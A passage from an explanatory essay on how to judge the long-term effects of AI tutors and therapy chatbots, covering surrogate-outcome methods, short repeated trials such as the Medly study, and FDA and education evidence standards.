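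Xu and colleagues propose judging a proxy by the decisions it leads to. Surrogate regret is how much worse those decisions are than the best possible ones, here 0.05 SD. Surrogate gain is how much better they are than treating nobody, also 0.05 SD here. Surrogate efficiency compares them with random assignment, which here does better by 0.025 SD. Developers can estimate all three even if one trial recorded only the long-run outcome and another only the proxy, as long as both drew on the same population and recorded the same background information.

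Margueritte and colleagues explain that getting the average right is a weak test because almost any measure that a treatment changes will give the right average effect if you multiply it by a suitable number. In the example, multiplying the effect on practice scores by 0.6 gives the correct average of 0.15 SD. But it predicts 0.18 SD for confident pupils, who actually gain 0.1, and 0.12 SD for struggling pupils, who actually gain 0.2. Their method searches for a combination of early measures on which the treatment's effect matches its effect on the long-term outcome within each type of person. It still requires the surrogacy condition and comparability.

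The most direct check is to randomly assign people to the personalised system or a simpler rule, then compare their long-run outcomes. The trial in the Taipei programming course did this, but it measured outcomes only up to the final exam.

### Worst-case and adaptive methods

Two methods from November 2026 could help developers who have to act before the long-run outcome is known. One is the worst-case method of Liu and colleagues, which decides how much weight to put on a proxy when the data leave its value uncertain. In a simplified version, predicting each person's treatment effect from the proxy beats ignoring the proxy by

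2βC − β²V,

where β is the weight on the proxy. V is the average squared effect on the proxy, and C is the average of each person's effect on the proxy multiplied by their effect on the outcome. A trial can only narrow C to a range, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't.

Suppose V is 1. If C is known to be 0.5, the best weight is 0.5, which gives an improvement of 0.25. If C could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the cautious choice is a weight of 0.1, which guarantees an improvement of only 0.01. If C could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5, any nonzero weight might make the predictions worse than ignoring the proxy, so the cautious choice is zero. The method gives up a lot of accuracy for safety, which suits decisions about depression better than decisions about the wording of hints.

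The method can also adjust for a new population, such as one with more beginners. It assumes that beginners there would respond as beginners did in the old trial, so it can't correct for a setting that changes how people respond. Liu and colleagues illustrated it with kidney function at 18 months as a proxy for kidney function at two years. Most developers of tutors and chatbots face a much longer gap.

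*Adaptive experiments with observational data* (Kawato, 2026) shows how to run a trial more efficiently when its outcome is a surrogate index, the kind of prediction that economists tested on job training in California. Once the index is ready, the experimenter recruits participants gradually. As their early results arrive, she learns how much the index varies in each group and assigns more of the next participants to the group where it varies more. If its standard deviation is twice as large with the treatment as without it, two-thirds of the new participants get the treatment. Her confidence interval is wide enough to stay valid however often she checks it after a preset starting point, so from then on she can stop as soon as it excludes zero.

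In simulations of a shop that gives out coupons, this design reduced the variance of the estimated long-term effect by 13.1 percent compared with assigning half the customers to each group. The trial stopped after an average of 1,846 participants instead of 2,062. Adapting the trial to immediate purchases instead of the index increased the variance by 9.8 percent.

But this method ends the experiment once the predicted long-term effect is clear, without waiting to measure the actual effect. If an intervention affects the long-term outcome in ways the proxies don't capture, the experimenter will reach the wrong answer sooner. The method is best for choosing which interventions deserve a long trial, or for settings where earlier long trials have already confirmed that the index predicts the outcome.

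### Two objections

One objection is that waiting for evidence deprives people of benefits now. In the worked example, if the new method were postponed for a year, each pupil in that year would lose an expected 0.07 SD. Knowing the method's true effect would let the developers drop it if it does harm, which would raise the expected gain by 0.014 SD per pupil. If the only alternative were to launch the method and never check it, it would take five more year groups to make up for a year's delay (0.07 / 0.014 = 5).

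That is a strong argument against delaying low-stakes changes, but not against measuring their effects. Launching with a 1 percent holdout reduces the average pupil's expected gain by 0.0007 SD, a hundredth of the loss from waiting, and still provides the evidence. Waiting makes more sense when the harm could be severe or permanent, or when people already have something that works.

The other objection is that models change so quickly that any long study will describe a product that no longer exists. Harrison and colleagues propose short randomised trials that teachers can repeat as the software changes. They tested Medly, a tutoring platform built on language models, with pupils in Years 9 and 10, mostly aged 13 to 15. For four weeks, some pupils spent about half an hour a week on Medly and others spent the same time revising however they liked. A separate platform randomised the pupils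 and analysed the results, so teachers didn't have to.

The Medly group scored 13.95 out of 35 on a test of the material, compared with 11.39 for the control group, a gain of 0.33 SD (interval 0.18 to 0.48). But 30.7 percent of pupils missed the final test: 33.2 percent of the control group and 27.7 percent of the Medly group. If the additional 5.5 percent missing from the control group would have scored 1 SD above those who stayed, that would explain about 0.08 SD of the gain. The other missing pupils could also have biased the result if different kinds of pupils dropped out of each group.

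Repeating such trials would show whether the gain holds with a new model or in a different school. But if each trial lasts only four weeks, none of them would reveal fade-out. Schools could fix this with little extra effort, because these pupils will take national exams within about two years. If researchers linked each trial to its pupils' exam grades, they would learn how well four-week gains predict exam gains across many versions of the software. That would give developers the past interventions they need for the third check, and the results would be useful even after the early versions are no longer used.

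Results from an older version of a tutor remain relevant as long as the new version helps pupils in the same way. Harrison and colleagues note that features such as adaptive practice change more slowly than the models behind them. An update that makes a tutor more likely to give away answers would be a reason to collect new results.

### What regulators and education bodies ask for

The FDA's outside advisers discussed AI therapy on 6 November 2025, using the example of a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they noted that the relationship between engagement, symptoms and clinical outcomes may not be well understood and would be important to study. They wanted outcomes that suit the condition and the patients, including patients' own reports, and doubted that a waiting list is a good comparison.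 That doubt applies to the Therabot trial and, to a lesser extent, to the trial with Israeli students.

The advisers were more comfortable with AI treatment for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. For versions sold without a prescription, they asked for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period, but the summary doesn't give its length. They also wanted companies to keep collecting the same kinds of evidence after launch and to track trends.

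The FDA has not yet turned this advice into requirements. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that explicitly sets no expectations for evidence. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency may want more evidence when software is more directive or autonomous and when its mistakes could do more damage. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for thorough monitoring afterwards. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington thinks formal guidance could be years away.

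Accepting more uncertainty at launch would resemble accelerated approval for drugs, and it would have the same weakness if nobody acted on bad results. The monitoring would also need a comparison group. A pilot scheme already lets some companies offer digital devices to Medicare patients while they report how the devices perform. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists four participants, two of which use generative AI. As Covington notes, the discussion paper leaves open which AI products count as medical devices, so many of the chatbots people confide in may face none of these requirements.

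Evidence standards in education mostly concern whether a study shows cause and effect, and much less how long the effect lasts. The Every Student Succeeds Act, an American law of 2015, sorts school programmes into four levels of evidence. The top level requires at least one well-designed randomised study with a statistically significant benefit. The second accepts studies that compare similar groups without randomising, and the third accepts correlations that adjust for differences between pupils. The lowest requires only a research-based reason to expect a benefit, along with efforts to study the programme's effects.

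The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews studies for the US Department of Education, also considers how many pupils dropped out and whether the dropout rate differed between groups. It rejects tests that are too close to what the programme taught. England's Education Endowment Foundation pays independent evaluators and gives a trial a lower security rating when more pupils drop out. None of these bodies requires a test months after a programme ends, so an AI tutor could meet their standards with a gain measured in the programme's final week. A school choosing a tutor should therefore also ask how pupils did on a later test taken without the tutor.
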